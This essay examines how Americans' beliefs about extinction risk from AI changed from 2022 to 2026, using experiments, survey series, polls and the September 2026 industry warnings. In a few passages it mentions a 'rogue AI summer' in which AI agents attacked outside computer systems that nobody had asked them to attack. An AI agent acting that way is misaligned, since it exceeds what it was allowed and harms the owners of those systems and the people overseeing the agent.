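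Kestin and Soares report that their data are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to raise their estimates as if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. This rules out luck, but it doesn't distinguish persuasion from politeness, since both would raise estimates. They also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign of real changes in belief. It may be, but a rousing evening could raise both estimates and confidence for a while. They acknowledge most of these limitations, including the pressure to agree. Another limitation is that Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk.

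The organisers could have learned more with the same hall and speaker by inviting 200 people who wanted to attend, choosing 100 by lot for that evening and surveying all 200 before and afterwards. The other 100 could have come to a second talk a month later. Both groups would have been equally interested in the subject, but only one would have heard the arguments by the time of the second survey. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a similar design for written material. Its researchers survey people before and after they read one of five packets, including a "Doomsday" packet of articles on severe risks from AI. They included that packet to check whether a single reading session can shift opinion enough for their survey to detect.

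### Months, repetition and people in the industry

Nearly all of these researchers measured people's opinions within minutes or hours after they read or watched something. The exception is the study that followed students for two weeks after they watched *Robot and Frank*. We therefore don't know whether someone who finds extinction more plausible after reading five headlines still does a month later.

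This matters because people encounter warnings about AI repeatedly. Suppose the Zurich headlines raise a person's rating by 0.28 points, half of the accumulated effect wears off each week, and the person reads a similar batch every Monday. The effect would level off at 0.56 points just after each reading and 0.28 just before the next. If none of it wore off, ten weeks of reading would add 2.8 points, enough to move someone from near the bottom of the five-point scale to near the top. Real readers would probably get bored or encounter opposing arguments. The published experiments are compatible with either pattern, so their small effects don't prove that years of exposure have small effects too.

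Hardly any of the participants in these studies build AI. Field's experiment with short readings included too few researchers, and Gates's interviews had no comparison group. No study has combined random assignment, a long follow-up and participants from the industry.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could separate the AI safety community's effect on people's beliefs from the beliefs that lead people to join it. Fellowships in AI safety often have more good applicants than places. One of them could fill its last 50 places by lot from 100 equally qualified applicants, then ask all 100 for their p(doom) every six months. The applicants would already be interested in AI risk, though, so we would learn little about how the community would affect engineers who had never thought of applying.

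## How beliefs moved after major events, from ChatGPT to the warnings of September 2026

When warnings about AI lead the news every day for a month, pollsters can get some idea of the effect on people's beliefs by asking similar samples the same question shortly before and after. If the answers change by more than chance would explain, the events may be the reason. Experimenters can't test this directly because they can't reproduce such a month.

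This inference can be wrong for several reasons. Opinion may already have been moving in that direction, something else may have happened in the same weeks, or an effect may have faded before the next poll. The easiest mistake to avoid is comparing different pollsters. In a poll of 9–11 May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Ortutay and Sanders reported on 8 October, put the figure at 64%. In both polls, 27% called the pace about right, and nearly all the difference is in the share who said "too slow", 2% in May and 8% in October. A difference in samples or wording is a likelier explanation than a sudden rise in support for faster AI, especially after a month of warnings that AI might kill people.

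### Who thinks of AI without prompting

The Existential Risk Observatory has run the longest series of surveys on extinction that uses one method. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans on Prolific to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. It counts people as aware of the risk from AI if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they write only "technology". The share counted as aware rose from 7% in the first wave to 34% in August 2026.

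The latest wave had 300 participants. If they were a random sample, the margin of error on the 34% would be

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.054,

or about five points either way. A change between two waves has a wider margin because both figures are uncertain. The table assumes that the earlier waves were the same size.

| Wave | Named AI | Change in points | Margin of error on the change | Average rise per month | Events since the previous wave |
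|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4.7 | 1.25 | ChatGPT spreads; open letter asks for a pause |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5.5 | 0.25 | Open letter compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6.3 | 0.45 | *AI 2027*; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7.2 | 1.25 | Rapid AI progress; incidents involving AI agents |

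Every rise except the one between April 2023 and April 2024 is larger than chance would usually produce, though the first is only slightly larger. The two fastest rises came in the months after ChatGPT's release and in the first eight months of 2026. In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The Observatory suggests that faster progress, what it calls the "rogue AI summer", and the media attention may have caused the latest rise.

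The survey dates allow only a loose match between events and changes in awareness. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, before the first wave, so that wave is not a true baseline, although many people had probably not yet heard of ChatGPT. The pause letter came out only weeks before the second wave, at about the same time as GPT-4, and no poll can separate their effects. The one-sentence letter on extinction, from May 2023, falls in the period with the slowest rise in awareness. It may have had little effect on the public, or its effect may have faded in the eleven months before anyone asked again.

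The Observatory admits that some participants don't take the questions seriously, and doesn't think the 34% means much by itself. The same problem affects every wave, so the rise is more informative than the level. But the people on Prolific may also have changed. If more of them now earn money by rating chatbots' answers or have taken other surveys about AI, they will think of AI sooner than other people do. Some may also have answered the 2026 survey by asking a chatbot to name three likely causes of extinction.

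The series also improves the comparison with Britain. In April 2024, 15% of the Observatory's American participants named AI, and four months later 9% did so in Rethink Priorities' British survey. If the two organisations counted answers in much the same way, Americans were already somewhat more likely than Britons to think of AI.

People's answers changed much less when the pollster brought up extinction. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found 46% concerned about the end of the human race. In November 2023, YouGov (2023) found 43% among 1,989 adults, and the figure was 45% in the spring of 2026. The share who named AI on their own doubled between April 2023 and December 2025, but the share who expressed concern when asked was about the same in spring 2026 as in April 2023. The events of those years probably raised what the Observatory calls "awareness" more than belief, making AI come to mind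 more easily without persuading many people who had not found the danger plausible before.

### A resignation, an essay and a dismissal

The warnings of September 2026 began inside the industry. Over the first weekend of the month, OpenAI published several blog posts expressing worry. In one, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote about the dangers of recursive self-improvement and how poorly the world had prepared for it (Newton, 2026, *The AI safety vibe shift*). On Monday 7 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". By Thursday the post had 159 million views.

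Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon backed Coxon, writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and estimating the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to develop such a plan. His reply got another 41 million views. On Wednesday Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that day, wrote that if a superintelligence were built without more robust alignment, he expected humanity to permanently lose control of it, and that most people could then die. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes the public reaction as an online panic.

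By Friday, President Trump had said that he had no concerns about extinction from AI, while staff at AI companies, American lawmakers and the European Union were calling for limits (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*).

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that one of that summer's incidents had persuaded him that a group of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage.

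Amodei proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each leading company with about the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not want to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to work on alignment.

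In the essay, Amodei also says he changed his mind about what companies should do, and how soon. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and compares studying them to doing human psychology with bacteria. He had considered the danger serious for years, and told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He dates his change of mind to "the last few months", before Coxon resigned, and doesn't credit Coxon with it. The resignation may still have affected when he published.

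Other executives responded within two days. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that AGI is a greater danger than nuclear weapons. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had delayed a new model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. The delay is better evidence of concern than a post, because a company gives something up by delaying, but OpenAI also had to meet a cybersecurity threshold, and concern about cybersecurity is different from concern about extinction.

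Trump did not change his position. According to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), on Sunday 13 September he called the warnings exaggerated and said that "negative forces" were making claims about things that wouldn't happen. He said he opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. People can oppose a slowdown for that reason whatever they think about extinction, so his opposition alone is weak evidence of what he believes.

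### Why this warning spread

Another safety researcher had already resigned in protest before Coxon, leaving Anthropic in February to study for a poetry degree because of distress about the pace of progress. Newton says that resignation caused only a minor stir. Hubinger had also been giving similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, says Coxon's post made little impression on him at first because he had seen so many like it.

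In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He writes that the summer's incidents, and AI's solution of a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow, had made people outside the industry wonder whether they should pay attention. Newton gives a similar explanation, and adds that Anthropic was by then worth $965 billion and that the public was already turning against AI.

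These explanations fit the difference between February and September. Both resignations were from the same company and for similar reasons, but only the second followed the summer's events. The Observatory's figures also fit, since awareness had already reached 34% before Coxon posted anything.

Hubinger's reply was also unusual because he was responsible for the problem he described and gave a number with a date. He still worked at Anthropic, so he was less likely to seem disgruntled than a researcher who had resigned. Axios suggests that people outside the laboratories understood the number differently from how researchers meant it. A researcher may say "10%" to express great uncertainty about a technology without precedent, but a passenger who heard from an aircraft manufacturer's head of safety that a plane had a 10% chance of crashing would get off. If that is right, many readers were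 reacting to the discovery that the people building the technology thought it might kill everyone and were building it anyway, rather than weighing an argument about superintelligence.

Publicity also helped. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects Coxon also asked safety groups to share the post, which is normal practice, but he doesn't think anyone expected it to spread so widely. Lambert had no reason to favor Coxon's cause, since he considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

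All of these explanations came after the post had spread, and they may all understate the role of luck. If each public warning has a 2% chance of spreading widely, whatever it says, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 warnings will do so. Commentators will then look for what was special about it. The only real way to test these explanations is to use them to predict which of the next warnings will spread.

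View counts also exaggerate how many people a post reached. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for several, and many of those people live outside the United States. People who see a post may also not believe it. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes how Molly Kinder came across the warnings on her phone while walking home from her children's elementary school, and stopped abruptly. Reporters looking for frightened parents will find some, but they are unlikely to write about parents who read the same posts and weren't alarmed.

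### The polls that followed

Pollsters were soon asking Americans about the danger. The table leaves out Quinnipiac's result on survival, 73%, and its wording, which appear earlier.

| Poll | When | Sample | What people rated or chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
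| CBS News | Published 18 September | US adults | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worried that they will |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 September | Opt-in panel | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious": 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Adults, by random telephone dialling | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their daily lives | 53% harm, 34% good |
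| Quinnipiac | The same | The same | Which is more concerning, people using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own | 52% people, 33% agents |

The 17% of American adults in Politico's poll who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain" are hard to take literally, because that view is far bleaker than Hubinger's. Some may have meant that a risk almost certainly exists, and some online respondents choose extreme answers without much thought.

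About half of the people in that poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The second view was held by a minority even though 74% told Quinnipiac that month that they had little or no trust in those leaders.

Trump's dismissal of the warnings didn't persuade most of his own voters. While he was calling the warnings exaggerated, 60% of his voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters. Among Trump's voters, 44% wanted a pause in AI development. Without an earlier poll that used the same question, we can't tell whether the warnings had raised these figures or the president had lowered them.

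That problem affects almost every result in the table. Quinnipiac's 73% may be the most quoted figure from that month, but no one can call it a rise without a comparable earlier result. In March, Quinnipiac asked a different question, about AI in general, and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned. Because the questions differ, the seven-point gap doesn't show that concern fell.

In March, 55% of 1,397 adults told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in September, 53% said so. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll was about as precise, the margin on the change is about 4.7 points (√(3.3² + 3.3²)). The true change therefore probably lies between a fall of seven points and a rise of three, so a large jump in pessimism is unlikely.

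The earlier trend makes this result more surprising. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good had risen from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, or about a point a month. At that rate it would have reached about 61% by late September. The warnings probably didn't make people more optimistic, so the rise had probably stopped for some other reason. Many of the people inclined to think badly of AI may already have done so by March.

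But the question is about daily life, and people can become afraid of extinction without changing their minds about whether AI will help or harm them day to day. People who already expected more harm than good would also give the same answer after developing a new fear. The flat result is therefore good evidence that few additional people turned against AI in general in September, but weak evidence about belief in catastrophe.

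YouGov's repeated question about the end of the human race is more relevant, and probably does show a rise. In mid-September, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives said they were concerned. If liberals make up 30% of adults, conservatives 35%, and moderates and people without a label the other 35%, then about half of this last group must have been concerned in April 2023, when the national figure was 46%. If the national figure had stayed at its spring 2026 level of 45%, only 32% of the group would have been concerned in September, far below the 44% of conservatives. More likely, the group's concern changed little and the national figure rose to about 51%.

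This estimate depends on the assumed size of the groups, and it doesn't show which events mattered. The spring and September polls were five months apart, and both the summer's incidents and Coxon's post came between them. A pollster interviewing people throughout the week of 7 September could have compared those who answered on the Sunday with those who answered on the Wednesday. Hardly anything else would have changed in three days, so a sudden jump would have been good evidence that the resignation had an effect.

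Other polls show that attitudes were worsening before September. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become more negative about AI in 2026 after two years of improving attitudes. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In March 2025, 43% told YouGov that they had little or no trust in AI to give accurate information, and 50% said so by that August. Anger and distrust may have made the September warnings easier to believe, though people can feel both without expecting extinction.

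It is too early to know whether the fear lasted. A poll published by the Associated Press and NORC a month after Coxon's post found that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. But there is no earlier result to compare this with, and people can want human control of AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Finding out whether concern faded in the autumn would require YouGov and Quinnipiac to repeat their September questions word for word.

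### Protests, bills and votes

Unlike telling a pollster that AI may end humanity, joining a protest, sponsoring a bill or changing a vote means giving up time or political support, so such acts could show who takes the belief seriously. But people often have several reasons for the same act.

Public protest about AI safety seems to have been small. A photograph with Fortune's October report on the Associated Press poll shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on the subject. One photograph can't show how large a movement is, and few people protest about anything. The group supported restrictions on AI, which people might want out of concern for jobs or children's safety as easily as out of fear of extinction.

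Opposition to data centres is much more widespread, but it is even weaker evidence of belief in catastrophe. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed building one in their community. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list didn't include the danger of AI itself, which would presumably be a stronger objection than noise for anyone who expected a catastrophe.

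People can use AI and still fear it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected harm from it also rose. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of people who used AI every day were worried about it, almost the same as the share of all Americans. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe has little reason to give up a useful chatbot, because one person quitting would do almost nothing to prevent it.

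Some members of Congress acted on the danger before Coxon's post or within days of it. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid companies to develop superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development and instruct the government to seek international agreements. On 10 September, Axios reported that Republican Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation into one of the summer's incidents.

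The bill is a clearer sign of belief in catastrophe than Hawley's investigation, because a ban on superintelligence makes little sense to someone who thinks nobody can build it or it would be harmless. But Sanders has long criticised large technology companies, and a politician can sponsor a bill that has no chance of passing to draw attention to a problem. Newton was unsure whether this one could reach Trump's desk. Hawley doesn't need any view about extinction to investigate, since a senator might look into an attack on a company's computers whoever or whatever carried it out.

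As the November 2026 midterm elections approached, Ortutay and Sanders reported that AI data centres had become a prominent issue in major races. This is again weak evidence of a fear of extinction, since people have other reasons to object to data centres.

In The Argument's early-summer poll, nearly all the voters who thought extinction was likely ranked other issues higher, which also gave little reason to expect people to vote on the risk of catastrophe. Although 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, so even voters who took the September warnings seriously may have had no obvious way to vote on them.

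Election results are a poor measure of this belief. Suppose a campaign group favouring AI safety backs ten candidates and eight win. If those eight would have won anyway because their party was popular that year, the group will look successful even if none of the winners' voters had heard of Coxon. Pollsters could learn more by asking voters leaving polling stations which issues had decided their vote.
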